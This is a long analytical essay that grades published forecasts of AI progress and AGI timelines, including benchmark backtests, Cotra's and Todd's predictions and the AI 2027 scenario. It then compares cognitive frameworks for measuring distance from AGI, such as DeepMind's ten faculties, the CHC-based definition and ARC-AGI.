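Doubts about scales, tests and generality would matter less if forecasts based on these trends kept coming true. Several forecasters have published predictions precise enough to grade, and the results depend on what they predicted. Some predicted test scores, and some predicted real-world effects, such as a company's revenue. Others predicted AGI itself, and nobody can grade those predictions yet.

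### Test scores a year ahead

In a backtest, researchers use only older data to predict results they already have. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups.

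The simplest methods used an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores directly from release date or training compute. The others first predicted a general capability rating with a straight line, then converted the rating into a score. Predicting scores directly from release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting a rating first reduced this to 8.2 points if the rating summarised many benchmarks, and to 9.5 if it came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

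Almost every leading model had a Chatbot Arena rating, so Pimpale and colleagues used the Chatbot Arena method to predict what the best scores would be in January 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions of 421 people surveyed about a year earlier.

| Benchmark | Best score at the end of 2024 | Trend method | Median of 421 people | Best score at the end of 2025 |
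|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 87% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | – | 40% | 41% |

The trend method's forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. These errors are respectable for forecasts made eleven months ahead, since some backtest periods lasted only two months.

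It did much worse on RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts. Its central forecast for reaching 1 was December 2026, about a year too late. The 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, included the actual date but was too wide to rule out much. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative. They had fitted the method mostly to models that predated reasoning models, and METR, which supplied the RE-Bench scores, had not put much effort into getting the best performance out of each model.

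The 421 survey respondents were far closer on RE-Bench and slightly further off on the other two benchmarks. Epoch AI suspects they underestimated Cybench scores partly because some didn't extrapolate the existing trend and partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. The respondents were not typical forecasters, since most had heard of the survey through a newsletter or social media account about AI, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

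### Revenue and other effects

The same people did worse at predicting real-world effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them a starting value of $4.7 billion when the real one was about $6.4 billion. But even threefold growth from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

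An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters in an older Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and concluded that the experts had been about right overall.

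Individual forecasters' errors also change direction. Ajeya Cotra ranked third of the 421, although she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath and predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. A year later, her software forecasts were too low. Forecasters therefore can't improve their predicted dates just by correcting for last year's bias.

### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

In January 2026, Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR's longest reported 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The longest horizon at the time was just under five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to 24 because horizons might have been growing faster recently.

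By 5 March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so one more doubling would reach 24 hours, and ten months of the year remained. Even if horizons doubled only every seven months, 12 hours in February would become about 35 hours by the end of December, or nearly 70 if they doubled every 4.3 months.

Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its confidence interval was very wide, but other evidence also suggested a long time horizon. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra now guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

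The original forecast may never be scored precisely. Cotra had pointed out in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour time horizon accurately, and that the 80th percentile might be too long for METR to measure at all. A forecast can therefore be so far off that the test can't measure the size of the error.

Cotra had also made ten predictions about specific tasks, and graded them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra had given AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. AI had already done two of the easier tasks: finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably done a third, writing a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably produced a paper good enough for a top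 mathematics journal, though people doubted that it could explain the work well enough. It was nowhere near being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but the probabilities themselves look fairly good so far. They implied that AI would be able to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By mid-August it had done two or three of the easier ones and perhaps one of the harder ones. Cotra also notes that easily specified tasks like these tend to be easier for AI.

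### Who underestimated progress?

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd looked back over 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and they were only slightly so.

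Todd took many of these forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. Others came from a survey of AI researchers, the scenario *AI 2027*, and Todd's March 2025 article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
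| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

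Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most of the panel's but still much too low. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. The panel did better on the wider economy, where most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so very fast progress looked slow. On the logistic curve used by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rise from 2% to 4% is nearly as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as a rise from 10% to 12%.

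The timing of the comparison exaggerates how one-sided the errors were. If a quantity is rising, a forecast for the end of December can prove too low by April, but it can't be confirmed as too high until December. A review in October therefore includes many of the underestimates and few of the overestimates. For example, Todd's own prediction that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Cotra's reviews in March and August have the same bias.

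Grading forecasts before all their deadlines have passed doesn't explain why some errors were so large, such as the 28-year error on mathematics. But Todd chose which forecasts to include, and two of the most dramatic errors concern mathematics, where progress was unusually fast. Several of the others depend on the same improvement in models, so they are not independent evidence. When all the deadlines have passed, as with the 2025 survey, the errors on benchmarks are more mixed.

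Company leaders are harder to compare with the other groups because they made public statements instead of answering the panel's questions. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. A delay of up to a year is small, but if a five-year forecast of AGI were off by the same ratio, AGI could take up to 15 years.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is easier to grade as a whole because it set out a single path with dates and numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A note added in July put the figure at about 75%.

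They gave each prediction a *pace multiplier*, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted that the leading companies would reach $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took about six months, until October, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

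Lifland and Kokotajlo then averaged the multipliers within each category, such as benchmarks or revenue, and combined the categories. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected that method because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace and which they consider less central to AI progress. Their choice is reasonable, but it lowered the result by more than the July note raised it.

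The multipliers for individual measures varied widely. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, far below the predicted 85%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the project's original model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error.

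The forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research scored badly for a different reason. The AI Futures Project published the scenario before METR's trial found that AI was slowing experienced programmers down. It later decided that it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, and that improvements during the year had only brought AI up to about the level of usefulness the scenario had assumed at the start.

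In August, Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and got 70% to 90%. They had dropped some of the older predictions, including the inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the increase isn't only due to faster progress. They also judged the scenario's section on mid-2026 less accurate than its earlier ones. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as the scenario had predicted it would, and the largest numerical error was in the prediction of public attention to AI.

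The project also uses the pace to forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive: mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or early 2028 at 60%. These dates assume that the same multiplier applies to the whole path, including later stages in which AI does most of the research. Nobody has yet compared those stages with reality.

A pace of 75% also doesn't mean that the scenario's writers were off by 25%. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says they tried to describe what was most likely, and that people could debate whether the scenario's dates were medians or modes. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median when a forecaster thinks long delays are possible. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

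### Later, then earlier

The project's members moved those medians later over the rest of 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 until January 2025, then 2028 in February and the end of 2029 in August. Lifland's went from 2031 in April to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. Lifland's reasons, given in the LessWrong version, were corrections to the project's model, METR's finding about programmers, and early results from a new model.

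In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, their definition of AGI, back toward the present by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that AI had improved at coding faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Redwood Research made a similar change in 2026, almost doubling its estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15%, though it described its guesses as unstable.

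The largest change came in November, when Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, this had less than a 4% chance. They calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Yet in their August grading, AI's contribution to research had been much further behind the scenario than most other measures. The two gradings used different evidence, and such a large reversal in three months suggests that much of the change came from how the speed-up was measured.

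A single result that had a 4% chance under the project's model doesn't prove the model wrong, but it is evidence for models that made the result more likely. If the same speed-up had a 20% chance under a rival model, the result would make the rival five times more credible relative to the project's model than it was before. The evidence is weaker if the true speed-up was closer to 1.3, the bottom of METR's range.

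Over seven months, Lifland's median moved four years later. A year after that, Lifland gave at least a 35% chance of the same kind of AI arriving before 2028. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, but swings that large suggest that the medians depended heavily on the latest few months of evidence. Such medians are a poor basis for any plan that depends on a particular year.

The question also changed slightly. The project's documents had implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some members had explicitly assumed there would be none. Since August 2026, Lifland and colleagues have all made that assumption.

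### Why AGI forecasts have no score yet

Most AGI forecasts give dates that haven't arrived, and many don't define AGI precisely enough to be graded. Anthropic, for example, predicted powerful AI by early 2027. To assess this, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first had to define the prediction precisely enough to be proved true or false. It put the chance that the prediction, so defined, would come true at about 6%. It also said that intermediate predictions from Anthropic would have helped, because people could have checked them sooner.

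*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades another forecast of AGI by 2027, from the essay *Situational Awareness*. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade.

Even a precise forecast will be hard to score, because AGI arrives only once. If a weather forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on a hundred days, we can grade the forecasts by counting the days it rained. Kokotajlo wrote in February 2024 that the chance of AGI would reach 50% in about three years. Whether or not AGI has arrived by February 2027, that single outcome can't show that 50% was the right number.

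Accurate predictions of test scores show that a trend is regular enough to extend for a year or so, which every trend-based forecast of AGI requires, but they don't show that the forecast's threshold for AGI is right. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect AGI late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they think benchmark scores are weak evidence of how close AGI is. Someone with the second view can predict every score correctly and still expect AGI decades later than an optimist who makes the same predictions.

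Forecasts of AI's effects are probably a better test, because people who disagree about AGI are more likely to disagree about how useful AI will be in the meantime. Revenue has grown unexpectedly fast, which is some evidence for earlier dates for AGI, but only limited evidence, since customers will pay a lot for a system that is excellent at programming and poor at much else.

Forecasters can also check an AGI forecast's assumptions before the predicted date. Years before these forecasts, Cotra had estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train a transformative AI, using the human brain as a guide. A comment on the *AI 2027* grading quotes a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the assumed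 30%. Over five years, that compounds to a 243-fold gain in efficiency instead of a 3.7-fold gain. Cotra had identified algorithmic progress as the least certain part of the estimate, and the error in it was enough to make the whole forecast inaccurate.

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast, a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, will reach its target date much sooner than most AGI forecasts. To grade it, someone will have to judge whether an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best researchers. If governments or companies deliberately slow development, the forecast's main condition won't be met, and no one will be able to grade it.

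## How would a cognitive framework measure distance from AGI?

AGI forecasts are hard to grade partly because there is no accepted test for AGI. Google DeepMind's framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, is a design for such a test. It takes its categories from psychology and neuroscience, compares AI systems with a sample of adults, and gives each system ten results instead of a single one.

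The basic idea dates back to at least 2014, when *AI Evaluation* compared areas of AI research, such as reasoning, learning and perception, with the abilities that psychologists measure in people. It also named a drawback of testing abilities instead of tasks: "we no longer have a clear definition of the task(s)". There are no rules for which questions belong in a test of reasoning, as there are for what counts as winning in chess.

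### The ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

| Faculty | The ability to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Take in and process sensory information | Counting the people in a photograph |
| Generation | Produce text, speech, actions and other outputs | Pronouncing a sentence clearly |
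| Attention | Focus on what matters | Following one speaker in a noisy room |
| Learning | Acquire knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction | Picking up the words of a new language |
| Memory | Store information and retrieve it later | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Draw valid conclusions | Working out the likeliest cause of a fault |
| Metacognition | Know about, monitor and control one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right |
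| Executive functions | Keep thoughts and actions directed at a goal | Dropping a habit when the rules change |
| Problem solving | Find solutions to problems in a particular domain | Fixing a program that gives wrong results |
| Social cognition | Interpret social information and respond appropriately | Noticing that someone has been misled |

They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

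Each faculty contains narrower abilities, and it isn't always obvious where they belong. Working memory, which people use to do sums in their heads, is an executive function rather than a kind of memory, because it also needs attention and sometimes reasoning. Learning and memory are hard to separate but can fail in different ways. A system that can't take in a new fact has a learning problem, while one that forgets it by next week has a memory problem. Burnell and colleagues want AI systems to keep learning and to retain what they learn, but many current systems learn only during training or within a single conversation.

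The framework covers only what a system can do, not how it does it. Psychologists separate short-term from long-term memory because human brains do, but a machine may have no such division, so Burnell and colleagues would measure only how much it remembers, how accurately and for how long.

The framework leaves speed off its list of faculties because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, but it would still measure speed on every faculty. It also leaves out creativity, which is hard to judge objectively, and propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. A system with an excellent profile could therefore still take reckless risks.

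### From tasks to percentiles

The first stage is to test the system on tasks for every faculty, with each task isolating one faculty as far as possible. A logic puzzle printed in tiny letters on a photograph would be a poor test of reasoning, because a system could fail it by misreading the letters. The tasks have to stay private so that no system can train on them, and an independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results. Burnell and colleagues also want a wide range of difficulty, including tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and several formats for each faculty, since a quirk of format can raise or lower a score by itself.

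The second stage is to give people the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample has to represent the adult population to capture the full range of human ability. Participants must also have an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States, because real-world tasks rely on knowledge and skills that people usually develop through schooling.

In the third stage, researchers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. If it beats 620 of 1,000 people at reasoning and 180 at attention, it is at the 62nd percentile for reasoning and the 18th for attention. The ten percentiles make up its cognitive profile.

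A percentile has a clearer meaning than a raw benchmark score because it compares a system with a known group of people. But equal gaps in percentile don't represent equal gaps in ability. If ability follows a bell curve, the difference in ability between the 89th and 99th percentiles is more than four times the difference between the 50th and 60th. And once a system beats everyone in the sample, its percentile can't rise, however much it improves.

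Each percentile also needs a margin of error. Burnell and colleagues name three sources of uncertainty: badly made or repetitive tasks, tasks that don't isolate the faculty they are meant to measure, and the randomness of AI systems, which can give very different results on the same task. Researchers also have to combine many task results into one score for each faculty. They could take a simple average or use item response theory, which inspired the Epoch Capabilities Index.

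### How to read a profile

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the median of the human sample on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in at least some real-world situations. A system above the median on all ten faculties should perform well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at anything the framework covers. Burnell and colleagues would still want to scrutinize such a system further, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. For example, a thousand randomly chosen adults are unlikely to include a world-class mathematician.

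The framework would supply a scale and a human reference, but it doesn't specify which of these profiles would count as AGI, and the median and the 99th percentile are far apart.

Beating the median on all ten faculties is also hard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do it. Human abilities tend to go together, which raises the share, but it would still be only one person in 11 if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve. In that case, a system that just cleared this bar would be a better all-rounder than about 90% of the people it was compared with. Most people have a weakness somewhere and manage by choosing work that suits them and leaving the rest to others.

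### A definition with a score

Five months before DeepMind's framework, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar one and applied it to real systems. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

The framework's categories come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at one vocabulary test are usually good at another, but not always good at mentally rotating shapes, the two vocabulary tests probably measure a common ability. Most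 major intelligence tests given to individuals now follow the theory. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop it, co-wrote the paper.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues adapted one of McGrew's lists of human abilities for AI. The list has 16 broad abilities. They dropped six, including smell, touch and bodily movement, and made ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth ten points, so the total score is a percentage.

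| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gained most of its 30 extra points in reasoning, mathematics, hearing, vision and writing. It gained nothing in storing new memories, where a sample question is "What topic did we discuss yesterday with her?" It also got no credit for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. These scores are more than a year old and describe models that OpenAI has since replaced, so they are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

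Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the test, which is a higher standard than having a degree. GPT-5's total of 57% therefore doesn't mean it was 43 points short of a typical graduate, since many graduates would presumably lose points in mathematics or music. If a typical graduate scored 85%, the gap would be 28 points, but no human sample took the tests, so the actual gap is unknown. Burnell and colleagues cite Hendrycks and colleagues' definition among earlier efforts that lack robust comparisons with people and don't cover all of human cognition.

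Hendrycks and colleagues also describe tasks and give examples instead of building a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This protects the definition from the saturation and contamination that undermine ordinary benchmarks. But they acknowledge that two graders can give the same system different scores, so a five-point rise from one model to another could come from a change of grader.

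Both frameworks list ten abilities, but the lists only partly overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, whereas DeepMind excludes it. Mathematics is a separate domain in the Hendrycks list but part of reasoning and problem solving in DeepMind's. Social cognition is one of DeepMind's ten faculties, while Hendrycks and colleagues give only two points out of 100 to working out what other people believe and scatter a few other social skills across knowledge and vision. A system with no grasp of other people could therefore score over 90% on the Hendrycks framework and fail DeepMind's.

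### Levels of AGI and the speed of learning

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by DeepMind researchers, had already compared AI with human percentiles. It rates a system's performance and generality separately. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme, which runs from Level 0, no AI, to Level 5, better than every human. Level 4, called "virtuoso", requires at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Deep Blue had reached it in chess and AlphaGo in Go, but no general system had. The levels name stages of progress, and the 2026 framework is an attempt to work out how to measure which stage a system has reached.

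François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, instead defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Suppose two students both score 90% on a Spanish exam, one after ten weeks of lessons and the other after ten years. The first learned far more efficiently, but a test of skill alone can't tell them apart. A company can also raise its model's skill at almost anything by buying more training data.

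The ARC-AGI tests try to measure this by setting puzzles that nobody can prepare for. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. Progress has been fast. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, while the average person scored 60% (*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition reached 24%, at 20 cents a task. On 6 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* reported that Yi-Chia Chen had won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize by scoring 91.25% on hidden grid puzzles. These figures don't form a single trend, because the systems were of different kinds and had different cost limits.

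The third version replaces grids with small video games that come without instructions. ARC Prize says that people find the games easy and that they reward efficient exploration. The winner of the *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* scored 12.58% in August 2025. A year later, GPT-6 Astra took the full test and scored 62.7% with the standard set-up's restrictions and 99.9% without them.

ARC Prize looks for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. Its tests are good at exposing a weakness, but once AI overcomes it, the organisation has to look for another. The scores therefore measure how much of one gap AI has closed, but don't show which others remain. A cognitive framework provides a list of them, and a famous success may add little to the total score. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC-AGI puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points,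 so full marks there would have raised its total score only from 57% to 60%.

### Building the missing tests

Good tests exist for some of the faculties in DeepMind's framework, including perception and problem solving. To fill the largest gaps, Burnell and colleagues launched a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle in March 2026, with tracks for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had a month to design a test and try it on leading models. Prizes totaled $200,000, half for the two best entries in each track and half for four grand prizes.

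One of the winners in executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes how it works. In the farm games, the player gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes. One Claude Haiku model had put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this "a critical mistake", wrote "I must finish what I started", and kept building. In the battle games, the player must discover which creatures beat which. The model Qwen3-30B found a winning match on its third turn, then spent about ten turns confirming that the alternatives were worse, and by then the rules had reversed.

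The games need almost no knowledge and only simple arithmetic, so there are few explanations for these failures other than poor planning or inflexibility. zxsimon also worries that the results may not show the models' best performance, since wording can affect how well a model does, and suggests testing each model with a range of prompts.

Metacognition is harder to isolate, because a model asked how confident it is may have learned to produce plausible figures without using them in its decisions. zxsimon suggests making the model bet instead. Suppose a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $3 and declining to answer costs nothing. If p is the chance of being right, the expected winnings from answering are p − 3(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only when p is above 75%. A model that tries to maximise its winnings will therefore answer only when it estimates its chance of being right to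 be at least 75%, and testers can check how often those answers are right.

Other researchers have measured metacognition in different ways. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests, among other things, whether a model can coherently explain how it reached an answer. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) has 452 items across the same five faculties as the competition, each followed by questions about how the model thinks it performed. A model might explain its reasoning fluently and still bet badly, so its metacognition percentile could depend heavily on which test the researchers chose.

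The competition's results were mixed. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (Lothian, 2026) describes another executive-functions entry, in which a computer can calculate the best possible answer and grade how close each model came. One grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. But nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that another grand-prize winner was plainly AI-generated. An AI-written test could still be valid. Independent experts could find out by checking the questions and trying them on people, as the framework requires.

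Five people tested Turn Bench, and all of them found the battle games trivial. This shows that people can do the task, but five people are too few to place a model in the human range, because each person counts for 20 percentage points. DeepMind's paper profiles three hypothetical systems. To profile a real system, researchers need tests for all ten faculties and results from a representative sample of people, and the competition set out to supply tests for only five of the faculties. The table for GPT-4 and GPT-5 comes close to a profile of real systems, but its scores aren't percentiles.

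### Do human categories suit machines?

CHC theory describes how abilities vary together among people, and machines may not follow the same pattern. Repeating a list of digits backwards is a useful test for people because those who do it well also tend to reason well. A pocket computer can reverse a long list without being able to reason. The evidence about what a good score on a human test means came from people, so it may not apply to a machine that answers the same questions.

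zxsimon makes this point about work. Decades of research connect people's results on cognitive tests with their success in a profession, and little comparable research exists for language models. Turn Bench itself, by its designer's account, neither resembles real work closely nor shows that models behave the same way when the wording or setting changes.

Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition won't matter for AI, and they note that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They call their list a starting point and expect to revise it. They also accept that nobody has yet shown how a weakness in a given faculty affects a system's performance at real tasks, though a system that can't plan would probably struggle with long projects. In the meantime, they want anyone deploying a system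 to test it on the actual job as well.

People have to see, hear or touch words, while a language model receives them directly as data. Burnell and colleagues count reading text this way as a separate form of perception. They ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page, though it may process the text differently.

A cognitive framework works well for deciding whether a system matches human breadth, since that question is about human abilities by definition. It works less well for predicting what the system will be able to do. Two systems with the same cognitive profile could perform very differently as accountants if accountancy also depends on something the profile leaves out, which all people have but some machines lack.

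Borrowing categories from psychology helps keep the standard for AGI fixed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the people proposing the CHC-based definition can't revise the theory's list of abilities. A company that wanted to announce AGI couldn't simply drop memory from the list, for example. DeepMind's list offers less protection because an AI developer wrote it and could change it. Independent checks on the tests would help, but they wouldn't stop a developer from changing the categories.

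### Weights and averages

A fixed list of abilities still leaves many choices about how to measure them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that Hendrycks and colleagues had to make several themselves, including how to adapt human tests to machines, how much each domain should count and how to combine the results. It adds that their definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

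*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but uses very different weights. It keeps five abilities and gives half of the total to sensorimotor ability, on the grounds that the body is central to human thought. The other half is the average of quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. As a rough illustration, GPT-5 scored 100%, 70%, 40% and 100% in the nearest of the ten domains, an average of 78%. With a score of zero for sensorimotor ability, its total would be 39% instead of 57%.

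The averaging rule can matter more than the weights. An ordinary average lets strength in one domain offset weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this because general intelligence means being adequate at everything, and it compares models under a range of averaging rules. One stricter rule is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because it scores zero on memory storage. A single point in that domain would raise its ordinary average from 57% to 58% and its geometric mean from zero to 49%.

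Hendrycks and colleagues accept most of this criticism. They describe equal weighting as one of many possible choices, which they made to reward breadth. They also warn that the total could mislead, since a system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and would then in effect have amnesia. They compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

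DeepMind's framework has no total score, so it doesn't require weighting memory against vision, but it still requires weighting the tasks within each faculty. Memory, for instance, includes general knowledge and recall of particular events. Suppose a system is three standard deviations above the human average for knowledge and two below it for events. If the two abilities count equally, its combined score is half a standard deviation above average, and it passes the human median for memory. If knowledge counts for a quarter, the combined score is three-quarters of a standard deviation below average, and it fails. A profile of ten scores can hide a failure within a faculty, much as a total score hides a failure in a domain. Publishing results for the narrower abilities would expose it, but people would have to interpret dozens of scores instead of ten.

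### Tools and workarounds

The two frameworks differ on how to treat a system that uses a tool to make up for an ability it lacks. Suppose an assistant saves notes on every conversation and searches them the next day to recall what it discussed. Because Burnell and colleagues would test the complete system, the notes would count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a false impression of generality. A model can also keep a lot of recent material in view at once, but this takes a lot of computation, can overload its attention and doesn't extend to work that builds up over days or weeks.

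Researchers could settle part of this disagreement by making the tests harder. If searchable notes are a poor substitute for memory, the assistant should start to fail when the delay grows from a day to three months and the notes grow to thousands of pages. If it keeps succeeding, there is much less reason to call its memory defective.

Some tests no longer measure the intended ability when tools are available, however hard the questions are. A system that can search the web doesn't need to remember any history, so a history quiz would measure only how well it searches. Giving people the same tools keeps the comparison fair, but the quiz still measures only search. Burnell and colleagues call these "thorny issues" and would decide them separately for each test, so two laboratories could follow the framework faithfully and publish different profiles of the same system.

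### Choosing the people

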